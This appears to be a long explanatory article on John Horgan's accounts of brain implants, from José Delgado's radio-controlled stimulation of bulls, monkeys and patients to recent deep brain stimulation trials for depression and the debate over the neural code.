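# John Horgan on brain chips: José Delgado's experiments and the doubts about merging minds with machines

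## What did José Delgado do, and how does John Horgan tell the story?

A brain chip, or brain implant, is a device with electrodes in or on the brain that records neural signals, stimulates neurons, or does both. José Manuel Rodríguez Delgado (1915–2011), a Spanish physiologist who worked at Yale, built some of the earliest radio-controlled implants and used them in the 1950s and 1960s on cats, monkeys, chimpanzees, bulls and hospital patients. He is best known for stopping a charging bull in 1963 by pressing a button on a handheld transmitter. In 1974, amid public controversy over brain research, he moved to Spain, and American neuroscientists largely stopped citing him.

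John Horgan profiled Delgado for Scientific American in *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips* (2005) and asked what had become of him. Horgan was a staff writer at the magazine from 1986 to 1997 and wrote *The End of Science*. He later became a columnist on the magazine's website, where he often wrote about implants. *Meta-Post* lists his pieces on cyborg warriors and on whether people need implants to keep up with robots.

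The 2005 article is based on two days of interviews at Delgado's home in San Diego, when Delgado was about 90 and keen to defend his record. Much of it therefore relies on his memory of events from some forty years earlier. The article's doubts about what brain chips can do are also mostly Delgado's, including his remark that nobody knows how the brain encodes complex information. In September 2017 Horgan posted an edited version under a new title, *Tribute to Jose Delgado, Legendary and Slightly Scary Pioneer of Mind Control*. The two versions differ on some substantive points, and Delgado's own writings contradict both on a few technical details.

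### Reading and writing

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate by firing spikes. A spike is an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and runs along the neuron's fibre towards other cells. An electrode is a conductor that touches the tissue. Delgado's were fine steel wires, insulated everywhere but the tip. Researchers can use an electrode to read from the brain, by recording voltage changes near the tip and interpreting them, or to write to it, by sending in current that makes neurons around the tip fire when they otherwise would not.

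Stimulating neurons can have an effect even if nobody understands what they were doing beforehand. In *Evolution of Physical Control of the Brain*, a lecture at the American Museum of Natural History on 6 May 1965, Delgado (1965) described stimulation as a train of pulses "without code, without specific meaning, and without feedback", which reaches whatever neurons lie within the electric field. He compared it to a finger on the button that launches a man into orbit. The finger starts the sequence, but existing machinery carries it out.

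### The stimoceiver

Delgado came to Yale on a fellowship in 1946 and joined its physiology department in 1950. The department's head, John Fulton, had reported that a violent chimpanzee grew calm after surgeons destroyed her prefrontal lobes, a finding that helped inspire lobotomy in humans. Delgado told Horgan he thought the idea "absolutely horrendous" and hoped electrodes could replace such surgery. He followed the example of the Swiss physiologist Walter Hess, who from the 1920s had used wires in cats' brains to induce rage, hunger and sleepiness.

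Delgado used radio to replace the leads that tied Hess's animals to the equipment. He explained in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969) that his stimoceiver could stimulate three points in the brain and transmit recordings from three channels. To connect it, he passed a thin shaft with several contacts through a small hole in the skull, fixed the shaft with dental cement and left a socket on the head where the stimoceiver plugged in. Some of his chimpanzees carried as many as 100 contacts.

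In his book, Delgado describes the stimoceiver as sitting outside the skin, strapped to a patient's head bandage or anchored to an animal's skull, although Horgan writes in both versions that it could be fully implanted. Delgado counted the wires that ran through the scalp among the limits of his studies, since they could let in infection. By February 1969 his laboratory had placed a different device entirely under the skin of a monkey and a chimpanzee. It had no battery and received its power by radio, but it could only stimulate the brain, not record from it. Delgado called a fully implanted device that could do both the next technical step.

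### The patients

Over two decades, Delgado implanted electrodes in about 25 people at a state mental hospital in Rhode Island. Most of them had schizophrenia or epilepsy. He told Horgan that he operated only on desperately ill patients whom no other treatment had helped.

It is uncertain whether Delgado was first, and Horgan's two accounts describe different firsts. In 2005 Horgan stated as fact that in 1952 Delgado co-authored the first peer-reviewed paper on long-term implantation of electrodes in humans, narrowly ahead of Robert Heath of Tulane University. In 2017 Horgan wrote only that Delgado "claims" a first, dropped the comparison with Heath, and changed the achievement to deep brain stimulation of humans. Deep brain stimulation now usually means continuous current to a region inside the brain, as in the treatment of Parkinson's disease, but in the patient interviews in Delgado's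 1969 book, the stimulation came in five-second bursts at least three minutes apart.

Horgan's 2005 article describes two patients whose cases bear on free will. One clenched his fist when Delgado stimulated his motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls the muscles, and could not stop himself. "I guess, doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will," he said. Another turned his head from side to side under stimulation and insisted that he was doing it on purpose, to look for his slippers. Horgan left both out in 2017. The second case is harder to interpret, since the current may have produced a real urge to search, or the man may have made up a reason for a movement he had not chosen. In *Neurorights in History*, a review of Delgado's book, Schleim (2021) cautions against treating such cases as proven illusions of the will. In his view, Delgado's patients either knew that something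 outside them had caused the effect, or the situation was unclear.

The fist is easier to explain, because Delgado had measured how electrical stimulation competes with voluntary movement in animals. In a 1965 lecture, he described a cat with an electrode in the brain region that moves the left hind leg. While the cat stood still, 1.2 milliamperes barely lifted the paw off the ground, 1.5 raised it about four centimetres and 1.8 bent the leg completely. He then used food to entice the cat to jump off a table and switched on the current in mid-air. At 1.5 milliamperes, the current had no effect and the cat landed well. At 2, the leg bent and the cat landed badly. Delgado wrote in 1969 that stimulation "always prevailed over free will", but he added that the intensity had to be appropriate.

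Stimulation deeper in the brain changed moods. Horgan describes a young epileptic woman who was calmly playing a guitar when the current came on. She smashed the guitar against a wall, narrowly missing a researcher's head. In the passage Schleim quotes from Delgado's book, the current was 1.2 milliamperes in the right amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. Seven seconds in, the woman threw the guitar away and attacked the wall, then paced for several minutes until she calmed down. The same thing happened on two different days. She had a history of violent outbursts, so the current may have triggered a reaction to which her illness already made her prone.

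The best-controlled human result came from an 11-year-old boy with epilepsy, who had electrodes in his brain for six days to guide an operation. Delgado's team taped his conversations with a therapist without telling him when the current was on, and two independent investigators counted his words. Seven stimulations at one point in the temporal lobe raised his output from an average of 17 words in two minutes to 88, and he became much friendlier. Seven stimulations elsewhere had no significant effect on his speech. This is good evidence that the location of the stimulation mattered, but it comes from one child.

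The method disappointed Delgado as a treatment. He had some success with chronic pain, and one man injured in a car accident was able to go back to work. But results varied between patients and even within the same patient, and he told Horgan that he turned away more people than he treated.

### The macaques and the lever

Delgado worked far more on animals than on people, and he focused especially on aggression. In a colony of macaques, one male usually dominates, eats first and keeps much of the cage to himself. Delgado put electrodes in such a male's caudate nucleus, a deep brain region that helps control voluntary movement, and stimulated it for five seconds every minute for an hour. The other monkeys began to move about freely and even crowded him. About 12 minutes after the hour ended, he had reasserted his dominance.

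Delgado then let the monkeys control the stimulation. A lever in the cage triggered the male's implant, and a female learned to pull it when he threatened her. Delgado wrote that "the old dream of an individual overpowering the strength of a dictator" had come true, at least in his colonies. Horgan quotes the line and notes that Delgado liked to describe animals in human terms. The result is also hard to interpret because, according to Delgado's lecture, the male walked less during the hour of stimulation. A monkey that has trouble moving won't attack others, and they may become bolder around it, whether or not its temper has changed.

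Delgado's control over the animals was also limited, because the effect of the current depended on their state. When he stimulated the red nucleus, another movement centre, in a female called Ludi, she turned her head, stood up, circled, walked on two legs, climbed a pole and came down again, avoiding obstacles on the way. He repeated this more than 20,000 times over two weeks. But the routine shrank to a slight head movement as she fell asleep, and when she was hungry and had fruit in front of her, it shrank to a short turn or disappeared.

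### The bull

The bull experiment took place on a ranch near Córdoba in 1963. Some accounts, including Horgan's earlier Discover article, *The Myth of Mind Control* (2004), date it to 1964. But Delgado's 1965 lecture cites a talk on radio stimulation of fighting bulls at a meeting in Madrid in February 1964, which fits 1963 better.

Delgado never published a full scientific report of the bull experiment. The fullest account is a chapter he wrote in 1981 for a Spanish encyclopedia of bullfighting. *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado's Radio Controlled Bulls* (Marzullo, 2017) summarises the chapter and translates part of it. Delgado and the ranch hands sedated the bulls with a tranquilliser gun, opened two holes in each skull and inserted between 14 and 28 electrodes, without a published atlas of the bull's brain to guide them. The trials began a few days later.

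The chapter concentrates on two animals. Delgado stimulated the left caudate nucleus of the first, a bull named Cayetano, raising the current in steps. At 0.1 milliamperes nothing happened. At 0.5 the bull turned its head to the left and held it there, at 0.7 it spun in a full circle, and at 0.9 it circled faster. Current on the right side made it turn the other way.

Lucero is the bull in the famous photographs. When it charged a bullfighter, Delgado applied 1 milliampere through electrodes in the caudate and the thalamus, a relay region next to it, and Lucero stopped and stood still, blinking and breathing regularly. Delgado then went into the ring himself, with a cape in his right hand and the transmitter in his left. He let the bull come within two or three metres before he pressed the button. When he had backed away behind a wooden barrier and switched off the current, the bull immediately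 charged again and rammed the barrier. Once, the circuit failed and Lucero reached him, but only frightened him.

The public heard of the bull experiment after the 1965 museum lecture, where Delgado showed slides. Horgan's 2017 text says the New York Times ran its front-page story the next day, but the story appeared eleven days after the lecture, on 17 May. Osmundsen (1965), in *'Matador' With a Radio Stops Wired Bull*, called the experiment probably the most spectacular demonstration ever of changing an animal's behaviour through "external control of the brain". He also described a second button that made the bull turn to the right and trot off.

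Delgado believed that he had inhibited the bull's aggression. Elliot Valenstein, a neurophysiologist at the University of Michigan, thought that Delgado had only interfered with its movements. Horgan's 2005 version gives this objection in a photo caption, where unnamed critics say that the current forced the bull to turn left. The 2017 version names Valenstein and adds Delgado's answer. Delgado shrugged and told Horgan that the experiment "naturally could be interpreted in one way or the other", but he stood by his original claim.

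A forced turn explains Cayetano's behaviour well but Lucero's poorly, since Lucero simply stopped. According to Schleim's summary of Valenstein's 1973 book *Brain Control*, the current probably interrupted motor behaviour in general. That would explain both bulls, and Delgado's own chapter supports it. He wrote that at 0.8 milliamperes, a bull that was eating stopped chewing and a bull that was walking stood still, though neither activity is aggressive. He also tried to make docile bulls fierce, but the stimulation produced movements without attacks, which he attributed to badly placed electrodes.

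One observation supports Delgado. In his 1969 book, he reported that after repeated stimulation the bulls tolerated people in the ring for several minutes without charging. An effect that outlasts the current is hard to explain by blocked muscles. But the bulls may also have been tired from charging repeatedly, and Delgado gave no comparison with bulls that had received no current.

Marzullo, a neural engineer, asks whether you would be less angry if someone stopped your punch in mid-swing by stimulating your brain. Heart rate or blood pressure might have helped to show whether the bull was calmer, though they would have been hard to record during a charge. Delgado left no behavioural scores or table of animals, and apparently nobody examined the brains afterwards to see where the wires had been. He did concede that the effect varied from bull to bull, while reassuring bullfighting purists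 that nobody could use it to cheat. The experiment is therefore sound evidence that a radio signal can interrupt a movement already under way in a large, freely moving animal, but weak evidence about the animal's state of mind.

### Paddy

Delgado thought the experiment in which he recorded brain activity and responded to it with stimulation deserved more attention than the one with the bull. In June 1969, he and three colleagues fitted a chimpanzee called Paddy with a stimoceiver that transmitted the activity of her amygdala to a computer in the next room. The computer detected spindles, bursts of waves that lasted about a second and normally came several times a minute. Each time, it sent back a radio signal to stimulate a part of her brain where current was unpleasant. Horgan writes that the stimoceiver detected the spindles, but in Delgado's account the computer did.

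The spindles had fallen by 50 percent after two hours, and by 99 percent after six days with two hours of feedback a day. Paddy had also become quieter, less attentive and less motivated in tests, although she still did visual and smell tasks without errors. Horgan reported her listlessness in 2005, commenting that she was "not exactly a picture of health", but left it out of the 2017 version, which makes the result look cleaner than it was. He doesn't mention in either version that her brain waves and behaviour were back to normal two weeks after Delgado disconnected the computer.

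The computer only had to recognise the shape of a spindle, not interpret what it meant to Paddy. That might be enough for the use Delgado had in mind, a device that would recognise the first electrical signs of an epileptic seizure and stimulate an inhibitory area in time to prevent it.

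## Why did brain-implant research collapse in the 1970s, and what happened when it returned?

In 1969, the year of the Paddy experiment, Delgado published *Physical Control of the Mind: Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. Five years later he had left Yale, and American research on brain implants was running out of money and people. The research revived in the 1990s with better hardware. Implants have since become an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, but their value for depression is still disputed.

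### The psychocivilized society

In 1970 the New York Times Magazine described Delgado's psychocivilized society as one whose members "would influence and alter their own mental functions". He thought humanity was close to "conquering the mind" and could use the technology to make "a less cruel, happier, and better man". In his view, "Construct thyself" would replace the ancient advice to know thyself.

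The book also set out the limits of stimulation and played down what Delgado called "Orwellian possibilities", in which scientists enslave people through electrodes. The physicist Philip Morrison, reviewing it for Scientific American, found it thoughtful and up to date but ominous. Some of Delgado's money came from the Office of Naval Research, which made critics more suspicious. He told Horgan that electrical stimulation could raise or lower aggression but could not direct it at a target.

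### The scandal

According to Horgan, the trouble for brain-implant research began with *Violence and the Brain* (1970), by Vernon Mark and Frank Ervin, two Harvard researchers with whom Delgado had briefly worked. Horgan says they suggested that brain stimulation or psychosurgery (surgery on the brain to change behaviour) might quell the violent tendencies of black people who rioted in American inner cities. The research of Delgado, Mark and Ervin inspired Ervin's student Michael Crichton to write *The Terminal Man*, a best-selling novel about a bionic experiment that goes wrong.

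In 1972 Robert Heath of Tulane University published an experiment on a 24-year-old gay man he called patient B-19. Horgan quotes Heath's paper at length in a 2017 column for Scientific American, *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. The man had epilepsy and depression and was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so it is doubtful that he consented freely. Heath put electrodes in several brain regions, including the septal area, which researchers had linked to pleasure, and gave him a button to stimulate himself. The man once pressed it 1,200 times in three hours. Heath later stimulated the same area while the man had sex with a prostitute Heath had paid.

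In his 2005 profile of Delgado, Horgan wrote that Heath had tried to change the man's orientation, and in his 2017 profile that Heath claimed to have changed it. Heath did claim success, and said that B-19 went on to have a ten-month affair with a married woman. But his experiment had no control condition, and Horgan cites a later review that casts doubt on the lasting change. The button-pressing is also ambiguous, because a man can press a button compulsively without enjoying it much. Scientific American reported that the neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge used the case in 2008 to illustrate this difference between wanting something and liking it.

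The psychiatrist Peter Breggin grouped all four researchers with advocates of lobotomy. In testimony entered into the Congressional Record in 1972, he accused them of seeking a society in which everyone who deviates from the norm would be "surgically mutilated", and called Delgado "the great apologist for technologic totalitarianism". Grouping him with advocates of lobotomy was unfair to Delgado in one respect, since he had taken up electrodes to avoid lobotomy. Horgan thinks Breggin's testimony is the source of a false story on the internet that Delgado testified before Congress.

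Elliot Valenstein objected on scientific grounds. According to Horgan, his book *Brain Control* (1973) argued that stimulation was much less precise and helped patients much less than its proponents often suggested. His doubts extended beyond the bull experiment. For instance, Delgado claimed to have suppressed the "maternal instinct" of female monkeys, but Valenstein suspected that here too the current had merely interfered with movement. Delgado replied that he had made many of the same general points in his own writings.

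Meanwhile, strangers began to accuse Delgado of putting stimoceivers in their heads. One woman sued him and Yale for $1 million. In 1974 he accepted a Spanish minister's invitation to help organise a medical school in Madrid. He insisted to Horgan that he was not running away and that the offer was too good to refuse. He said the minister had promised him much better facilities than he had at Yale.

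In Spain, Delgado gave up implants for devices that worked from outside the skull, including a helmet that delivered electromagnetic pulses. "Implanting electrodes, this is brutal," he told Horgan in a mock growl. He tried the new devices on himself and his daughter, and had some success treating tremors in Parkinson's patients.

### Why the field collapsed

Horgan's account gives several reasons for the collapse. Ethical controversy hindered the research, grants dried up, and the results were unreliable. Drugs seemed safer and more effective, so researchers moved to psychopharmacology. Delgado thought his own work had become obscure because most databases left out the 1950s and 1960s, so later scientists didn't know his papers.

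Delgado's explanation can't explain why money ran out in the 1970s, when he was one of the best-known neuroscientists in America, though it may hold for a young researcher searching a database in 2005. His move also mattered, because he then published mostly in Spanish journals. He admitted that he had done many important things but followed none of them up in depth, which he called "a great defect." This left later researchers with less to build on.

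Drug treatments explain what researchers turned to better than why they abandoned brain implants. Horgan credits the later revival of implant research partly to a growing recognition of the limits of drugs for mental illness, so the advantage of drugs over implants was smaller than it had looked.

The scandal's timing fits the collapse well, but the scandal did not end every career. Heath, who had run the most notorious experiment, remained head of his department until 1980. Delgado had limited his work on patients for medical reasons. A young woman who had been in and out of jails and mental hospitals for violence begged him to operate, as did her parents. He refused because he thought stimulation was too primitive for a case with no discernible neurological disorder.

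The weak results were therefore probably the main cause of the collapse, with the scandal determining when it came. Doctors and families would have defended a treatment that reliably helped desperate patients, but few defended psychiatric implants. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because Horgan gives no figures for the lost grants and much of his story rests on Delgado's word, but what happened after the revival supports it.

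### The revival

Horgan dates the return of implants to the decade before 2005 and credits better computers, electrodes, microelectronics and brain scans. By his count, more than 70,000 people then had cochlear implants, which feed sound signals to the auditory nerve. More than 30,000 had brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and roughly as many people with epilepsy had a stimulator on the vagus nerve in the neck. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021) put the number of people living with a neural implant at 200,000 or more, but that total covers all conditions and does not show how each type of implant has grown.

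Horgan gives the example of Kari Weiner, a 17-year-old with dystonia, a disorder that causes uncontrollable muscle spasms. She had spent seven years in a wheelchair. Surgeons implanted electrodes in her brain when she was 13, then repaired her twisted muscles and lengthened her tendons. After these operations, she could walk unaided.

American regulators approved deep brain stimulation for tremor in 1996, according to *Neuromodulation for treatment-resistant depression*, and for Parkinson's disease more broadly in the early 2000s. Medtronic then adapted its Parkinson's implants for anxiety and depression, according to Mother Jones' *Who Holds the Clicker?* The hardware is less conspicuous than a stimoceiver strapped to a head bandage. Science News' *What's it like to live with deep brain stimulation for depression?* describes two slight bumps on the head, wires under the skin of the neck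 and a battery-powered unit in the chest.

### Two failed trials

The excitement about depression began with Helen Mayberg, a neurologist at Emory University. Brain scans had shown that a region called Brodmann area 25 was overactive during sadness. In 2005 she and her colleagues reported that stimulating it had relieved severe depression in four of six patients. The study was open-label, meaning that patients and doctors knew the current was on. Patients in such studies may improve because they expect to, or because a devoted research team is looking after them.

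St. Jude Medical, a device maker for which Mayberg consulted, paid for a larger test called BROADEN. Holtzheimer, Husain and colleagues (2017) reported the results in *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*. Surgeons operated on 90 patients, all of whom had failed to respond to at least four earlier treatments. About two weeks later, a computer assigned 60 of them to real stimulation and 30 to a sham, in which a programmer pretended to program the device but left the current off. Only the programmer at each site knew who was in which group.

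A patient counted as a responder if their depression scores, averaged over months four to six, had fallen by at least 40 percent and their general functioning had not worsened. Twelve of the 60 patients who received real stimulation responded (20 percent), as did five of the 30 who received sham stimulation (17 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. During the study, 28 patients had a total of 40 serious adverse events, eight of which the researchers attributed to the device or the surgery.

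Horgan broke the news to his readers in March 2014, in *Much-Hyped Brain-Implant Treatment for Depression Suffers Setback*. He was right that the trial had stopped, and some prominent journalists who had praised the treatment had not mentioned it. But he got several details wrong:

- Citing an industry newsletter, he wrote that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had suspended the trial. The agency had required a halfway check on whether success was still likely, and the check put the chance at 17 percent. The rule for stopping was under 10 percent, so the trial passed, but St. Jude ended enrolment anyway. The blogger Neurocritic (2017), in *BROADEN Trial of DBS for Treatment-Resistant Depression No Better than Sham*, had made the same mistake and corrected it.
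- He wrote that Mayberg did not take part. She was an author of the paper and one of the three experts who chose the surgical targets.
- He mentioned "sham" surgery. Every patient had the real operation, and only the current was missing.

Mayberg told Horgan she suspected that the stimulated patients had done worse than expected, the controls had done better, or both. The published figures show that the stimulated patients did worse. The researchers had expected 40 percent of them to respond, and half that many did. The placebo effect was not unusually strong, since 17 percent of the control group responded, slightly below the expected 18.5 percent.

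Medtronic backed the second trial, RECLAIM, which stimulated a different target, the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, parts of the brain's reward circuitry. In earlier open-label work on that target, more than half the patients had responded within a year. Dougherty, Rezai and colleagues (2015), in *A Randomized Sham-Controlled Trial of Deep Brain Stimulation*, assigned 30 patients to real or sham stimulation for 16 weeks and counted a 50 percent improvement as a response. Three of 15 patients responded to real stimulation and two of 14 to the sham. *The ventral capsule and ventral striatum* reports that average scores fell by about eight points with the current on and about nine with it off. Horgan's 2015 column *Much-touted Deep-Brain-Stimulation Treatment for Depression Fails Another Trial* quotes Dougherty as saying, "We can't separate out active treatment from placebo."

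Longer follow-up supported the treatment much more strongly in BROADEN than in RECLAIM. After two years, 48 percent of BROADEN's stimulation group were responding, MDedge (2017) reported, more than doctors would expect from ordinary treatment in such patients. In RECLAIM the figure was 23.3 percent. Neither trial still had a sham group by then, and only some of the BROADEN patients stayed for the long follow-up.

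BROADEN may have underestimated the treatment's effect. The patients' current episodes of depression had lasted about 12 years on average, compared with five in earlier studies, and the protocol allowed few adjustments to the current in the first year. Many patients improved only after doctors had more freedom to adjust it. However, the patients who started on sham stimulation also showed no significant benefit from their first six months of real stimulation. If the treatment works, it works slowly, and a six-month trial was too short to test it.

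### The patients in the trials

After his 2014 column, Horgan heard from Steve Ogburn, a former BROADEN patient who called himself "'collateral' damage from that study". Horgan wrote about him in *Patient in Failed Depression-Implant Trial Tells His Painful Story* and urged readers to watch a 15-minute video Ogburn had made. That column contains almost no medical detail. Horgan's point was that reporters had introduced the public to patients who woke up smiling, and nobody had looked for the others.

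In 2018 Horgan returned to the subject in *Journalists Offer Sharply Divergent Views of Brain Implants for Depression*, admitting, "I'm not neutral on this issue." He recommended the work of Danielle Egan, who had followed Ogburn and a lawyer she called Jim. According to Egan, researchers classed Jim as a responder, although he told her that he had felt no benefit and had suffered a range of adverse effects. Jim killed himself in October 2017. One disputed case can't overturn a response rate, but it is a reason for caution about rates from studies with no sham group, which depend heavily on the researchers' ratings.

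Egan also reported in Mad in America that 17 of BROADEN's 30 authors had received grants or consulting fees from St. Jude. Such ties would tend to bias results in a favorable direction, so they make the negative finding more credible and the hopeful reading of the follow-up less credible.

### Depression trials since then

A Dutch team had already obtained a better result with a different design. They first adjusted the stimulation for each of 25 patients, with everyone aware that it was on, until the response was stable. Then 16 of the patients received six weeks of real current and six of sham, in random order. Psychiatric News (2016) reported that, according to the researchers, the benefit could not be attributed to placebo effects. The design addresses the complaint that BROADEN never found the right settings. Its weakness is that patients who have had the current on for months may notice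 when it is turned off. *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression* reports that 11 of the 25 had improved significantly after two years.

Other encouraging results come mostly from open-label work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, treated 26 patients in Shanghai. Half responded, and 35 percent reached remission (few remaining symptoms). The team reported the blinded part of the trial separately. They also recorded from the implants and found, in 17 patients, that weaker theta waves (a slow brain rhythm) in the target region before treatment were associated with greater improvement three months later. If this holds up in larger groups, doctors could use recordings to choose patients, which neither BROADEN nor RECLAIM did.

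In *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression*, Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg (2025) still call the treatment effective, citing a meta-analysis in which half of 275 patients were long-term responders. All three declare ties to device makers, and they acknowledge that no regulator had approved the treatment for depression. A new American trial, TRANSCEND, compares real and sham stimulation over a year, which BROADEN did not do. It should show whether the late improvement comes from the stimulation.

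In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University announced that all six patients in a trial of its DeepAxtiv system had responded and five had reached remission, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks. According to Zou's *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破* (2026), the team picks a target for each patient, converts recorded brain activity into a measure of symptoms and uses that measure to adjust the current. This is a more elaborate form of the loop Delgado built for Paddy. But Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) points out that the trial had no control group and that the team had published no paper. The trial was also no larger than Mayberg's first study, which had six patients.

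### "Little to show for it"

In *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, published in November 2017, Horgan wrote that scientists had experimented with neurotechnologies for mental illness for more than half a century and "have little to show for it". For depression that was fair, if a little harsh on the Dutch trial, and the situation has improved only somewhat since. *The neuroanatomy and connectivity of the ventral striatum and ventral capsule area*, published in May 2026, reports that randomised trials have still not shown consistent benefit.

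Horgan's claim is too sweeping for mental illness in general. His columns on modern implants concentrate on depression, but implants have worked better for obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Effectiveness of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant OCD* (Dufault, Potvin and Patry, 2026) pooled the studies and found that stimulation significantly reduced severe symptoms in both randomised and uncontrolled trials, with effects lasting beyond a year. Other treatments had failed these patients, so the gain matters to them even though they are few.

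Parkinson's disease lies outside Horgan's claim, but it shows that a treatment can work even though researchers do not fully understand how. Doctors found that 100 to 200 electrical pulses a second in one part of the thalamus relieved tremor. *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* mentions an early idea that the current acts as a "reversible electrical lesion", silencing tissue that surgeons would otherwise have destroyed. Because a tremor is visible, a doctor can turn up the current and watch the hand grow steady. BROADEN used 130 pulses a second, but its doctors had to wait weeks for a change in a questionnaire score before they knew whether to turn up the current.

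## Must scientists crack the neural code before minds and machines can merge?

Horgan argues that merging minds and machines, so that knowledge, skills or thoughts pass directly between brain and computer, would require scientists to crack the neural code, the rules that turn neural activity into perceptions, memories, intentions and thoughts. Doctors don't need the code to calm a tremor, because they can do that with electrical pulses without knowing what the neurons' signals mean.

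He set out the argument in his 2004 article for Discover. In *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), written for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he turned it against the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence outruns human intelligence, in many versions followed by people merging with machines. He posted a revised version on Scientific American's website in 2016 as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. The argument runs roughly like this:

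1. Downloading a skill, reading a thought or uploading a mind requires translating between neural activity and specific mental contents.
2. That translation requires the neural code.
3. Nobody knows the neural code.
4. The code may differ from person to person and change with experience, so a solution for one brain might fail for another.

Horgan concludes that such merging is not near and may never come.

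The enthusiasts Horgan was answering, such as the entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil, often argue from computing power. They suppose that a brain has a quadrillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) and that each handles ten spikes a second, which makes 10 quadrillion operations a second. By 2016 some supercomputers were faster. But counting each spike as one operation is itself a guess about the neural code. The total also depends on the assumed spike rate. In 2004 Horgan had assumed one spike a second and got a tenth of the figure. Even a correct total would not tell anyone how to program the machine. In *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, Horgan wrote that neuroscientists who simulate brains "don't know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out".

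Horgan has wavered on how long it will take to crack the code. In *Changing My Mind About the Mind-Body Problem* (2008), a short essay for the website Edge, he was "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would do it within a few decades, because electrode arrays and brain scanners were improving. The 2016 article is much gloomier. In both, he assumes that scientists must crack the code before minds and machines can merge.

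### The candidate codes

The oldest candidate for the neural code is the rate code, in which only the number of spikes in a given time matters. In the 1930s the British neurobiologist Edgar Adrian isolated sensory neurons from frogs and eels and found that a stronger stimulus made them fire faster, up to 200 times a second.

Horgan illustrates the main alternative, a temporal code, with two strings of digits, 010101 and 100011, in which 1 is a spike and 0 is a gap. Both contain three spikes, so in a rate code they are the same message. In a temporal code, the timing of the spikes also carries information, so they are different messages. Six time slots allow only seven counts, from zero to six, but 64 patterns. Some neuroscientists suspect that temporal codes predominate in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, because neurons there fire only once or twice a second on average, which leaves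 few spikes to count.

Other candidates involve groups of neurons. A population code carries information in the combined activity of many cells. For example, a neuron in a monkey's motor cortex fires fastest when the hand moves in one preferred direction, and more slowly as the movement departs from it. A middling rate could therefore mean a movement to either side of that direction, but the combined rates of several neurons with different preferences show which way the hand is moving. In a related idea, synchrony, neurons make a signal stand out by firing in lockstep. This might explain how a guest at a noisy party can follow one conversation.

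The "grandmother cell", a single neuron that stands for a single person or thing, is the other extreme. Most theorists had dismissed the idea as absurd. Then Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at Caltech, and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried showed pictures to epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains before surgery. One neuron in a patient's amygdala fired only for three different images of Bill Clinton. This does not prove that the cell responded only to Clinton, since no patient can look at every possible picture. Koch took it as a sign that small groups of cells might carry meaningful messages, which would be "incredibly difficult" to pick out from the noise.

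Walter Freeman of Berkeley doubted that the neural code would be found in spikes. He called them "errand boys" that bring raw sensory information into the brain, and thought the main processing happened in electrical and magnetic fields rippling across the cortex.

The brain may use several of these codes at once. Koch pointed out that smells change slowly while speech sounds change in a fraction of a second, so the brain probably encodes them differently. Miguel Nicolelis, who develops neural prostheses at Duke University, told Horgan that "it may not be proper to use the term 'code'". In this argument, "the neural code" can mean general rules that hold for every brain, as the genetic code holds for every organism, or any match, reliable enough to use, between one region's activity and one kind of content. Nobody has found general rules, and there may be none, but an engineer may need only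 a usable match.

### Every brain is different

Bruce McNaughton of the University of Arizona used up to 50 electrodes to record from the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, in rats. Once a rat had learned a maze, its neurons fired in the same pattern on every run, and often again while it slept. But other rats produced different patterns in the same maze, and a rat's pattern changed when researchers moved the maze to another room.

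McNaughton therefore doubted that scientists could compile a dictionary for translating neural activity into human memories in this century or the next. At best, he suggested, they might make one for a single person by recording all her neurons for years, along with everything she did and reported thinking. It would need constant revision and be useless for anyone else.

The British neurobiologist Steven Rose makes a similar point with an imaginary "cerebroscope" that records everything happening in a brain in real time. Suppose it records Rose as he watches a red bus come down the street. According to Rose, it could not reconstruct what he feels, because his response depends on his whole past, including the time a bus nearly ran him over when he was a child. Scientists would also need his life history and an account of the society he lived in, since he would feel differently about buses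 if terrorists had just attacked one.

Horgan infers that each psyche is "fundamentally irreducible", but the example shows only that the recording would not reveal what the bus means to Rose. It might well reveal that he is looking at a bus. In 1969, Delgado similarly thought better implants might one day identify the music a person was hearing, but not the memories and emotions it aroused.

Delgado raised a separate difficulty at the end of Horgan's 2005 profile. Learning a language or quantum mechanics means "slowly changing connections which are already there", he said, and "I don't think you can do that suddenly." Stimulation can only modify abilities that a person already has. The boy whose speech increased fivefold under Delgado's current, for example, was still using a language he knew. Delgado also thought the unknown code was an obstacle, but this objection would hold even if scientists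 cracked it. If someone's French depends on the strength of many connections, an implant would have to change those connections as well as deliver the right spikes.

### The cochlear implant objection

Horgan reported the best evidence against his own argument. A cochlear implant has several electrodes, each sending signals for a different pitch to the auditory nerve. One electrode may stimulate many neurons at once, which is nothing like normal hearing. When the implants came out in the mid-1980s, many neuroscientists expected them to work poorly. Yet after a period of adjustment, some deaf people's brains learned to use the signals well enough for them to hold a conversation over the telephone.

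Theodore Berger, an engineer at the University of Southern California who was developing memory chips, told Horgan that a chip's model of a memory cell would probably only need to be roughly right, because "the rest of the brain will adapt around it". If he was right, an approximate model might be enough, even if scientists hadn't cracked the neural code.

Horgan replied that the brain can make up for only some of what scientists don't know. Artificial retinas, for instance, had given a handful of blind people little more than flashes of light. Better hardware would not remove another limit of the comparison, which is that a cochlear implant restores a route for sounds to reach the brain but its user still has to learn what they mean, such as by studying French like anyone else.

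### A database of words

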